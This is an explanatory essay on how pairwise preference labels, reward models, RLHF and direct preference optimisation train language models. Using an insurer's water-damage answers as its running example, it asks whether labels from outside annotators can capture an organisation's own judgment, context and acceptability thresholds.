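# Teaching AI an Organisation's Own Judgment: The Limits of Preference Labels from Outside Annotators

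## How preference labels train a model, and what an organisation's judgment is

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. At that stage, a model holds a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in his *RLHF Book* (2026). The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then adds jumbled web-page text that includes a note on what kind of calendar year 2009 was. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further. One of the main kinds of data for this training is the pairwise preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better.

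The people who make these labels mostly work for data vendors. They are outside annotators, who do not work in the organisation that will use the model and need not know its field. That arrangement suits a general-purpose chatbot. But an insurer, an investment fund, a scientific journal or a court wants a model to decide cases the way it would itself, and it is less obvious that labels from outsiders can teach a model to do that.

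Suppose a customer asks an insurer's AI assistant whether their home policy covers water damage. Answer A confidently says that home insurance covers water damage, then explains what to photograph and how to claim. Answer B states what the policy document says about water and refers the customer to a claims handler. Given what they can see, many outside annotators would reasonably choose A, because it is friendlier and settles the question. The insurer requires B, for reasons the annotators are not shown. The policy may cover a burst pipe but not a slow leak, and only a handler can find out which one the customer has. Or perhaps the company once had to honour a promise that an employee should never have made.

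### From a label to a model's behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the recipe that Lambert calls canonical, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this set yielded many more comparisons than prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the assistant.

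A reward model is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any answer to a given prompt. Nobody supplies the right scores. The training data contain only pairs, a winner and a loser, so the developers need some formula that links two scores to a human choice. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

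P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the following loss, averaged over all the labels:

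loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In words, the penalty is slight when the reward model already puts the chosen answer well ahead, and heavy when it has the pair the wrong way round. A lead of 2 for the chosen answer costs 0.13; a deficit of 2 costs 2.13. Now suppose that eight in ten annotators choose the insurer's answer A over B. The loss is smallest where A leads by 1.39, because the sigmoid of 1.39 is 0.8. (In practice the ten would rarely label the very same pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, so a split like this one would show up only across many similar prompts.)

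Only the gap between two scores has meaning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. A high score therefore does not show that an answer is good enough for anybody's purposes. The labels have the same limitation. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* (2026) that the chosen answer is the better of the alternatives on offer, all of which may be wrong.

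The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback proper, or RLHF. The assistant writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score high. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, since the reward model is accurate only on text fairly close to the text it learned from. The goal is then to maximise

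average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β sets how heavily the drift counts. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Apply that to the insurer, with A and B equally likely at the start and A ahead by 1.39. If β is 1, the trained assistant favours A by four to one, the same odds as among the annotators. If β is 0.1, the odds are four to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Actual training stops short of the exact solution, but the direction is plain enough. A solid majority among annotators can harden into something close to a fixed habit in the model, and the two people in ten who chose B leave hardly a trace.

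Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant without a separate reward model. It calculates an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the assistant to its probability under the starting model. Training uses this reward directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the objective is the same as in RLHF, so anything missing from the labels is missing from this training too.

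The method can still work well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. But preference labels are now one of several training methods. The *RLHF Book* lists them alongside imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics, and describes them as mostly useful for style and for preferences too subtle to quantify. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, notes that developers also increasingly use AI models to judge answers. However, an AI judge working from a general rubric has no more access to the insurer's claims department than a contractor has.

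### What makes a judgment the organisation's own

Organisation-specific judgment means the decision that a particular organisation would stand by in a case where another competent organisation might decide differently. A handler's hasty reply therefore counts only if the company would uphold it on review. A reply that every sound insurer would give doesn't count, because it is simply a good reply and not specific to this insurer. Neither company would be making a mistake if a rival, just as careful, let its assistant confirm cover for burst pipes at once and accepted an occasional wrong promise.

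Fields differ in how much room they leave for an organisation's own judgment. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested language models against European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial and against old German consumer credit decisions. They argue that the court's doctrine comes close to a single standard that anyone can read. Lenders' decisions vary a good deal because lenders differ in their appetite for risk, their customers and the regulations they work under. An outsider is presumably much more likely to guess the court's decision correctly than a lender's.

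An organisation's judgment differs from personal taste. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There is no right answer, and readers don't have to justify their choice. For this insurer, though, B is the right choice over A. A claims handler may privately find B a bit stiff but will still send it, and so will the next person in the job.

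An organisation's judgment also differs from expertise. A lawyer who has spent twenty years on insurance contracts may know what policies of this type usually cover but not how this company wants its assistant to handle the question. In Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026), staff of the investment firm Bridgewater give another example. Any finance professional would label an article about a small company's stock-market listing as relevant to finance, but Bridgewater's investors do not want to read it because they follow whole economies. The staff could put this difference into words, though, and models sorted the articles better once the instructions separated relevant and interesting stories from relevant but uninteresting ones.

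Judgment also differs from obeying a written rule. If the insurer's handbook tells staff never to confirm cover, to quote the policy and to refer the customer on, then giving answer B takes no judgment. Staff need judgment when the handbook doesn't anticipate the situation. Suppose the customer writes that water is coming through the ceiling and asks whether the company will pay for an emergency plumber tonight. Quoting the policy and promising a call in office hours would follow the rule but fail the customer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), the AI company Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, notes that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot but often fail to anticipate a situation, while judgment can adapt but is less predictable.

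A longer handbook could not fully capture an organisation's judgment, because some of that judgment is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), called tacit knowledge: what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. An experienced claims handler, for example, may sense that a claim is odd before being able to say why. In 1991, the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson added the idea that a company also has an organisational memory, and retains what it has learned in its routines and culture as well as in the heads of its staff. Weller and Barkett draw on both ideas. No single document, and probably no single employee, contains all of an organisation's judgment. An insider, someone who makes the organisation's own decisions and knows its rules, history and aims, comes closest to having all of it.

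### The case against outsiders' labels

With those terms in place, the argument against relying on such labels has four premises:

1. The right answer depends on facts and standards that are absent from the prompt.
2. Outside annotators do not know those facts and standards.
3. A choice between two answers could not convey them fully even if the annotators did know them.
4. Averaging over annotators hides the few labels that do reflect them.

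The conclusion is that preference labels from outside annotators cannot, alone, teach a model the organisation's judgment.

Ouyang and colleagues supply good evidence for the claim about missing facts from their own labelling operation. Their contractors could not see the setting in which people would read an answer. At one stage the researchers asked them to mark answers as potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Whoever judges the water-damage answers is in the same position. Answer A might be fine on a general advice site but a liability on the insurer's own page.

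Outside annotators lack the organisation's knowledge almost by definition, and *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) observes that crowd annotators are typically not even experts in the field. But this limitation comes from who is hired to label, and an organisation can choose different people. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Peking University used 28 internal annotators to build a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. An insurer could likewise have its own claims handlers compare pairs of answers.

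The insurer could also give the outside annotators instructions. Lambert describes how a data buyer and a vendor agree, before work starts, on documents that set out priorities and many corner cases. Half a million dollars counts as a small contract for this work. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote detailed instructions, and they answered contractors' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the finished model therefore reflected the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. If the insurer's instructions said that an assistant must never confirm cover, competent contractors would choose B. But the knowledge would then come from the document, and the labels would only pass it along. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as one of three roles that an annotator's judgment can play. A sceptic will ask why the insurer should not give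 the document directly to the model instead of paying for labels.

The premise about what a choice can convey is more ambitious, because it would hold even if the insurer's own handlers did the labelling. According to *Creative Quality Alignment*, a preference pair conveys which answer was preferred but very little of the reasoning behind the choice. A handler may pick B because it quotes the policy, because it admits no liability, or because it is short, and the label is the same in each case. A defender of labels can answer that models are trained on thousands of pairs, and that the possible reasons become easier to distinguish when some of those pairs have a short answer that confirms cover and a long one that doesn't. Whether the premise holds therefore depends largely on the word "fully", and on whether the data includes pairs that separate the reasons.

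Averaging preference labels can lose relevant knowledge when only a few annotators have it. Suppose a few of the contractors used to work in claims, and they choose B. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't record who chose it or why. These scores tend to rank answers by average support, roughly what voting theorists call the Borda count, so the former claims staff are outvoted. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the average preference may be the wrong target where labellers disagree. But averaging does this harm because the knowledgeable annotators are outnumbered. If all the annotators were insiders who agreed with one another, it would mostly remove their occasional mistakes.

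### The reply: general labels plus instructions

Someone who thinks outside labels are good enough can accept much of the above and still argue that most of what makes an answer good is common to all organisations. An insurer and a court both want their assistants to be accurate, write clearly and admit doubt. On this view, labels from any sensible person teach these things, and the organisation can supply the small remainder in instructions.

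There is evidence that preferences carry over from one group of people to another. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose labels were used in training. Since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, there was not much room to do better. But they had all come through the same hiring process and worked from the same researchers' instructions. The experiment shows that one outsider's preferences resemble another's, but it did not test whether they resemble an insurer's.

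The large developers have designed their products around instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users conflict. Most of the guidelines in the 2025 version of the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, were defaults that developers and users could override. Askell and Carlsmith rely more on a model's general ability. They want it to exercise judgment as a senior professional does, without a checklist, and they use Anthropic's more specific guidelines largely to give it knowledge and context it lacks.

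On this view, outsiders' labels alone do not teach the organisation's judgment, but they do not need to. The insurer can write two sentences into the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to quote the policy wording and refer questions of cover to a handler. The assistant then gives answer B from the first day. General training also covers part of the flooding kitchen case, since any sensible adviser would first tell the customer to shut off the water. This is a strong reply to the original example.

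Thinking Machines, an AI company, rejects this outright in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026). The essay describes the know-how of a shopkeeper or a chef as local and constantly changing, and says that a prompt changes a model's surface but not its deeper habits. The company sells tools for training customised models and the essay reports no experiment, so its claim warrants some caution. The Bridgewater staff's narrower point, that a prompt can convey only what an expert manages to put into words, is harder to dismiss. When Weller and Barkett gave models an explicit statement of an organisation's past decision policy, it helped several models match the court but largely failed with the credit decisions, though the models were close to guessing on those anyway.

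The disagreement is over how much of its judgment the insurer cannot write down. If that is only a few odd cases, general labels and a decent set of instructions will do. It may be much more if handlers make decisions every day that the company stands by but that nobody there could have spelled out beforehand.

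## Whose judgment an annotator's label expresses

An outside annotator who picks the insurer's answer A over answer B might want to receive A, might think most customers would, or might believe the company would want to send it. The label is the same in each case. The insurer learns about its own judgment only if the annotator was trying to answer for the company and guessed right. Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what they are asking annotators for. Yet what they are asking for should determine which annotators they hire, what they tell them, how they check the work and how they combine the votes.

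### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three roles. In one, extension, annotators judge cases the system's designers have no time for, answering as the designers would. An insurer using annotators this way would hire people who seem likely to reproduce its claims handlers' decisions, and drop those who deviate too often. It would ask them which answer best fits company policy. To check their work, it would slip in pairs that its handlers had already judged (gold labels) and measure how often annotators agree with one another, since they are all trying to reproduce the same judgment. If five annotators split four to one, the insurer can accept the majority label and treat the fifth as noise. If a handler disagrees with all five, the handler's judgment stands. Coyne sees no reason for designers to hesitate to overrule people whose job is to reflect the designers' views.

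That seems slightly too quick for an organisation, where an annotator who has just read the handbook may catch a hurried handler's mistake. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, made a similar distinction between labels that apply one set view and labels that record annotators' own views. Where the aim is one set view, they treat disagreement as something to act on, because either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. The insurer should keep the final say but find out which of the two caused the disagreement.

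In the evidence role, annotators tell the designers something they do not already know, and it would be irrational to ignore it. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether standard home policies cover slow leaks. To settle that question, the insurer would ask insurance lawyers and probably go with the majority. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem. If eleven people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. But people who lack the relevant facts may each be right less than half the time, and then a majority is less reliable than a single person. By the insurer's standard, only two in ten annotators chose correctly between A and B. A majority of eleven such people would be right about 1% of the time.

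The evidence may instead concern opinion, such as whether customers find answer B cold. The insurer then needs a representative sample of customers with no special training, and it should record the share who chose each answer. It should not use gold labels or drop people who disagree with the rest, because it wants to measure that disagreement.

In the authority role, annotators' votes count because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the organisation must agree to follow their votes. An insurer might draw fifty policyholders by lot, ask whether its assistant should be allowed to confirm cover, and promise to abide by the result, in which case it could not then remove the policyholders who said yes. Majority rule is the usual default for counting the votes, but Coyne thinks the choice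 of rule needs a moral argument, not just a technical one, for example about whether a minority group should carry extra weight.

### Why the insurer needs extension

A sound insurer could send either A or B, so evidence about insurance in general cannot show which answer this company would stand by. Giving policyholders authority would replace the company's judgment with theirs. Extension is the only case in which annotators try to work out what this company would do.

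Coyne gives two more reasons for extension that suit a private company. The company's reputation depends on how its model talks to people, and if the labels express the company's own views, it cannot shift responsibility for the results onto the annotators. These reasons are weaker where the public has a claim to be heard. Coyne thinks developers should seek binding community input on politically contested questions, and worries that extension leaves too much power with a few designers.

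Coyne calls it flatly inconsistent for an insurer to rely on one group of annotators and advertise that its assistant reflects both the company's standards and its customers' wishes. Suppose the insurer recruits 100 customers at random, and 80 of them prefer A, while its own handlers chose B. If it keeps only the 20 customers who agree with the handlers, they may be good at extending the company's judgment, but they no longer represent its customers. If it instead coaches the other 80 until they choose B, the group still resembles its customers, but its labels now express the handlers' judgment instead of the customers' preferences.

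Extension and evidence usually conflict too, though Coyne allows an exception. If the insurer wants its assistant to be right about which valve shuts off the water, its preference is to follow the facts, so it should choose annotators who know plumbing, whether or not they think like claims handlers.

Coyne advises splitting the labelling by subject. The insurer could have lawyers check statements of law, ask a sample of customers about tone, and train a separate group to apply its policy on confirming cover. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some support for splitting. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. They also agreed more often with the researchers. Coyne concedes that splitting the labels does not settle how much tone should count against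 caution. For its own assistant, the insurer would presumably have to decide that too.

### Two approaches from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose their contractors accordingly. They labelled a set of texts themselves, then checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with 75% agreement as a rough cutoff. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts, looking for an average of about 6 out of 7, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

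The labels also depended on the instructions. While collecting training labels, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluation. A label therefore means something different in each phase, even if the same person made it. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, whereas two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

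In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, because they wanted to test the training method without prescribing what the words mean. The workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in one set of conversations, and in another they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

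The Anthropic researchers looked at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the early data and kept those who wrote well and raised varied subjects, guessing that they would also judge well. They did not select workers for agreement. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would serve as well as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. Coyne classes this as the evidence role. A later comparison of labels on about 320 examples found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called that poor, though they suspected that the sample was unusually hard.

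The researchers had a fair reason not to score workers on agreement. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because the replies were harder to choose between. A strict cutoff could have removed some of the best workers. An insurer would run the same risk if it gave its hardest claims questions to its best annotators and then ranked everyone by raw agreement.

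A reward model trained on labels from crowdworkers who often disagreed with Anthropic researchers still learned much of what the researchers wanted. It chose the intended answer 86% of the time on a set of comparisons the researchers had earlier written to test for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. This is good evidence that sensible people share most standards for a good answer.

But in all of the reward model's most confident mistakes on that test, it scored a thorough, well-written answer containing errors above one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the question was how US presidential elections work. One reply apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search, and the reward model scored it far below a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Researchers had written that example by hand, and it was probably unlike anything in the training data, which may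 explain part of the failure. Still, the crowdworkers themselves often chose replies with broken web links, although their instructions were to distrust links. Answer A would appeal to them for much the same reason.

### When the roles get mixed up

Coyne describes three ways that mixing the roles can make a labelling project go wrong. One is self-defeat, where parts of the project work against each other. Coyne's example is the Slack channel where Anthropic researchers discussed hard cases with their regular crowdworkers almost daily. If the project was meant to capture the workers' independent judgment, the researchers were diluting it with their own. Bai and colleagues also gave workers detailed instructions with worked examples, so the workers had less freedom than the stated aim implies.

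Coyne also finds OpenAI's tests on sensitive speech self-defeating, but this charge is less convincing. The main test measured whether candidates agreed with the researchers' own labels, which is what extension requires. The question about cultural groups does look like a search for outside knowledge, but it seems to fit Coyne's exception for designers who prefer to follow something beyond themselves, since Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted contractors sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

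Another failure is fragmentation. If instructions do not make the role clear, some annotators will follow what they take to be company policy, others their own taste, and others public opinion. The reward model then learns from a mixture. Coyne cites a sentence in which OpenAI told contractors to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. That sentence introduced a long document that defined each word, and all 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions were clear. But people can find the same document clear and still read it differently. The researchers told contractors to be stricter about truth and harm in high-stakes areas such as loan applications and legal advice, and in borderline cases to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. One careful contractor might treat the water-damage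 question as high-stakes and choose B, while another might treat it as borderline, imagine being the customer, and choose A.

The remaining failure, misattribution, occurs when what an organisation says about its annotators doesn't match what they did. Suppose the insurer removes every customer annotator who disagreed with its handlers, then tells a regulator that its customers chose the assistant's behaviour. It would appear to have passed some responsibility to the public while keeping control. Outsiders can detect this only if developers publish how they chose and instructed annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that OpenAI gave no further information about its annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

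### Can trained outsiders stand in for an organisation?

If extension works, the insurer can teach contractors what it wants and then pay them to apply its judgment. The InstructGPT study gives some reason to think it does. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and produced no training data, but preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the 40 contractors whose labels had trained it, so the model had evidently learned more than those 40 people's individual preferences. The second group's members also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group did.

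The comparison was easy, though. In one published example, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. InstructGPT starts the story, while GPT-3 produces more requests for stories. Anyone can tell which response is better without knowing OpenAI's standards. The 77.3% figure also measures how often the unscreened contractors agreed with one another, not how often they agreed with the researchers. Contractors who all chose the same answer would score 100% even if the researchers preferred the other one.

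OpenAI's earlier work on summarising text directly compared labellers' judgments with those of researchers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a project in which researchers gave Scale AI's labellers written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Despite this guidance, the labellers judged something other than what the researchers had in mind. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes the follow-up project, the labellers thought the model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

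For the follow-up, the researchers worked much more closely with labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room, holding office hours, showing them where they had disagreed with others, and sometimes discussing disputed cases on video calls. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a set of paired summaries, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so a trained labeller matched a researcher's judgment about as well as another researcher did. This is probably the best evidence for extension, but it does not isolate the effect of the coaching, because the researchers also began sending out comparisons in large batches between rounds of training.

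Screening workers seems to have mattered less than coaching them. Leaving out labels from workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. Taking the majority label from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if many of the disagreements were random variation around a shared standard.

In the same project, researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% when they discussed a comparison. A verdict reached through discussion is closer to what an organisation would stand by on review than one researcher's quick choice is. The 77% figure, however, measures how often labellers matched researchers' individual choices, not how often they would have matched the verdict the researchers reached together.

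Röttger and colleagues tested how much written instructions can do without this kind of conversation. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators who gave their personal view agreed 73.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those given a short definition of hate speech and 93.7% for those given detailed guidelines. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.20, 0.15 and 0.78 respectively. An insurer that only tells annotators to be "careful about cover" should therefore expect to get their personal opinions back, while a thorough guide could bring them close to a single standard.

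Röttger and colleagues point out that even long guidelines leave gaps, which annotators have to fill with their own judgment. The summarisation researchers met the same problem when they tried to explain how to weigh accuracy against brevity or style. They said that there were no hard and fast rules and that the labellers would learn through practice and feedback. A new claims handler learns the job in much the same way. This suggests that outsiders can acquire some of the knowledge an organisation cannot write down, provided somebody inside keeps correcting them.

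This would be harder for the insurer than it was for OpenAI. The people answering questions in OpenAI's chat room had designed the project and could say what they wanted. An insurer's standards are spread among claims staff, lawyers and managers, and the person in the chat room may not know why the company stopped confirming cover by email. Summaries are also easier to learn from, because the labeller can read the original post and see what is missing. A labeller can't learn from answer A about the promise that the company once had to honour.

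A high agreement score could hide the failure. Suppose any competent insurer would choose the same answer in 90 of 100 test pairs, and only the other 10 depend on this company's own way of doing things. An annotator who gets the 90 right and all 10 wrong scores 90%, well above OpenAI's cutoff. The insurer would do better to score the 10 separately.

The organisation could also ask annotators to record which rule they used for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this, and observes that most labelling projects lose the link between a guideline and the examples labelled under it. If an annotator chooses B and cites the rule against confirming cover, a handler can check the reasoning in seconds. If the annotator can't find a rule for the customer with water coming through the ceiling, the pair should go to a handler.

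## What a choice between two answers leaves out

Suppose the insurer stops using contractors and asks its most experienced claims handler to do the labelling. The handler reads the two answers on water damage and picks B. The stored record contains the customer's question, the two answers and a mark beside B. It does not include the setting in which the handler judged them, whether B was good enough to send or only better than A, or why the handler chose it. Hiring better labellers does not fill these gaps, because the label only records which answer was chosen.

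### The setting of the judgment

A rival insurer that tolerates an occasional wrong promise would prefer A. If a developer puts both companies' labels into one dataset, the reward model trains on the same question and answers with opposite labels. It can give the pair only one difference in score, so it cannot match both companies' preferences. If each company contributes the same number of labels, however large, the training loss is lowest when the two answers score the same, and the model then predicts either company's choice no better than chance.

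An insurer that trains only on its own labels avoids this clash, but settings also vary within a company. The question about water damage might come from a policyholder with a wet carpet or from a broker comparing products, and the company might want to answer them differently.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgment is basic if it applies in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic, because some further fact could reverse them. They therefore split the judgment into two steps, first settling the context and then judging the answers within it. The context might be a sentence about what matters, a description of the situation or a profile of the user, and the reward model takes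 it as input along with the prompt and the answer.

The split also shows where a reward model's errors come from. Write "lead" for the score of A minus the score of B. Then

error in the lead ≤ |true lead − predicted lead in the right context| + |predicted lead in the right context − predicted lead in the assumed context|

Suppose the true lead at this insurer is −2, so B is well ahead. A reward model that is given the company's identity predicts −1.5. Without that information, it predicts +1, as it would for a general advice site. This second prediction is off by 3, of which 0.5 comes from error about the insurer itself and 2.5 from using the wrong setting. Adding a sentence of context could remove the 2.5, whereas buying more comparisons would mostly reduce the 0.5.

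Context can be too specific to be useful. If it reads "the preferred answer is B", somebody has already made the choice that the reward model was meant to make. The insurer wants a context that it can write once and apply to many questions.

Pitis and colleagues tested whether models use context by building pairs of answers in which the context alone determines which answer is better. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples, with every context favouring one answer matched by another favouring the other. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about vitamins and the history of the topping suits a student finishing a nutrition project, while an answer about sales and supply chains suits a student entering a business competition. Without the context, models scored about 50%, as expected when each answer is preferred equally often. People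 who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with the intended label at least 95% of the time.

Given a one-sentence criterion, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90.1% of the time and an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters did so 86.7% of the time. Both fell to about 75% when the context described a situation and the model had to work out what mattered, which is closer to what an insurer's assistant faces. After further training on examples of this type, the reward model reached 98.5% with criteria and 96.2% with situations, but those test questions came from the same generator as the training questions. On a separate dataset where the preference also depends on context, the extra training raised the reward model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

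Models sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, and added an instruction that the user wanted bad examples, so poor answers should score high. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters still scored the visitor's preferred answer higher 69.8% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 39.3% of the time.

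*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a successor test, found that too much context is also a problem. It simulated users with values drawn from an international survey and with preferences about style, such as brief or warm answers. The best reward model's accuracy rose from 42% with no information about the user to about 75% with a full profile of around 200 value statements. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged correctly from those statements. But it shows that the questions were easy and that models lost about 25 points because they failed to find the relevant part of the profile. A reward model given an insurer's whole claims manual could have the same trouble finding the paragraph on water damage.

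Letting the model pick its own context does not clearly solve this. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgments, while a filtered set helped noticeably. The researchers kept only principles that led to the known right answer, which an insurer could do only for cases it has already decided. Developers can also give a reward model the company's own rules, as *RewardAnything* (2025) does with principles in plain language, though that paper does not settle how much small changes in wording matter. The insurer can therefore supply much of the missing context, but someone who knows the company has to select it.

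### Better is not the same as acceptable

Before an answer goes out, the insurer must decide whether to send it, withhold it or pass the customer to a handler. Comparisons cannot settle that, however many there are. Take any reward model r. For each prompt x, choose any number b(x) and add it to the score of every answer to that prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

Under the new scores, the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B is

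sigmoid(r′(x, A) − r′(x, B))
= sigmoid(r(x, A) + b(x) − r(x, B) − b(x))
= sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The added number cancels, so both reward models have the same loss on every label, and the labels give no reason to prefer one to the other. If r gives B a score of 2 and A a score of 1, scores of 12 and 11 fit just as well, and so do −8 and −9. A cutoff such as "send anything above 3" would not help, because b(x) can differ between prompts. An answer that scores 5 on one question may be unfit to send, while an answer that scores 1 on another is fine.

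Further training does not expose the problem, because the number b(x) cancels there as well. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, it multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, e^(b(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A trained reward model still gives each answer a definite score, which may track quality to some extent, but the comparisons never tested whether it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends checking a reward model on unseen pairs and on the behaviour it produces, and not treating its raw score as an absolute measure.

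Suppose the customer with water coming through the ceiling could get one of two answers. Answer A promises that the company will pay for a plumber tonight, and answer B quotes the policy and offers a call in office hours. Of 100 handlers, 5 would send A, 15 would send B and 80 would send neither. A form that accepts only A or B would probably record about three votes for B for every vote for A. The reward model would then learn to score B 1.1 higher than A, the same gap it would learn from those votes if B were an excellent answer.

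An obvious repair is to let labellers reject both. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as a third option and fix its score at zero. The probability of choosing answer i is then

P(i) = e^R(i) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where the 1 stands for rejection, since e^0 = 1. Dividing by the probability of rejection and taking logarithms gives

R(i) = log(P(i) / P(reject both))

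For the flooded kitchen, R(B) is log(15/80), or −1.67, and R(A) is log(5/80), or −2.77. B still scores 1.1 higher than A, but both scores are now below zero, so the assistant should call a handler. Adding a constant to both scores would change the predicted rate of rejection.

Rho and Lee tested the method on a common use of reward models, generating several answers and sending the one with the highest score. Across 1,000 prompts based on film reviews, the reward model passed 104 unacceptable answers as acceptable when there was a single candidate and 210 when it picked the best of 32. A larger pool contains more bad answers that the model overrates. Generating the 32 in two batches and requiring a higher score as the pool grew cut the number to 63. The labels came from a sentiment classifier with added random noise instead of people, so the experiment does not show that people apply a threshold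 as consistently as the formula assumes.

People's thresholds change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, averaging 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters kept the same ranking but became harder to satisfy, much as journal editors agree more on the order of papers than on each paper's category. Individual voters also became harsher over time, so keeping the same labellers would not prevent the drift.

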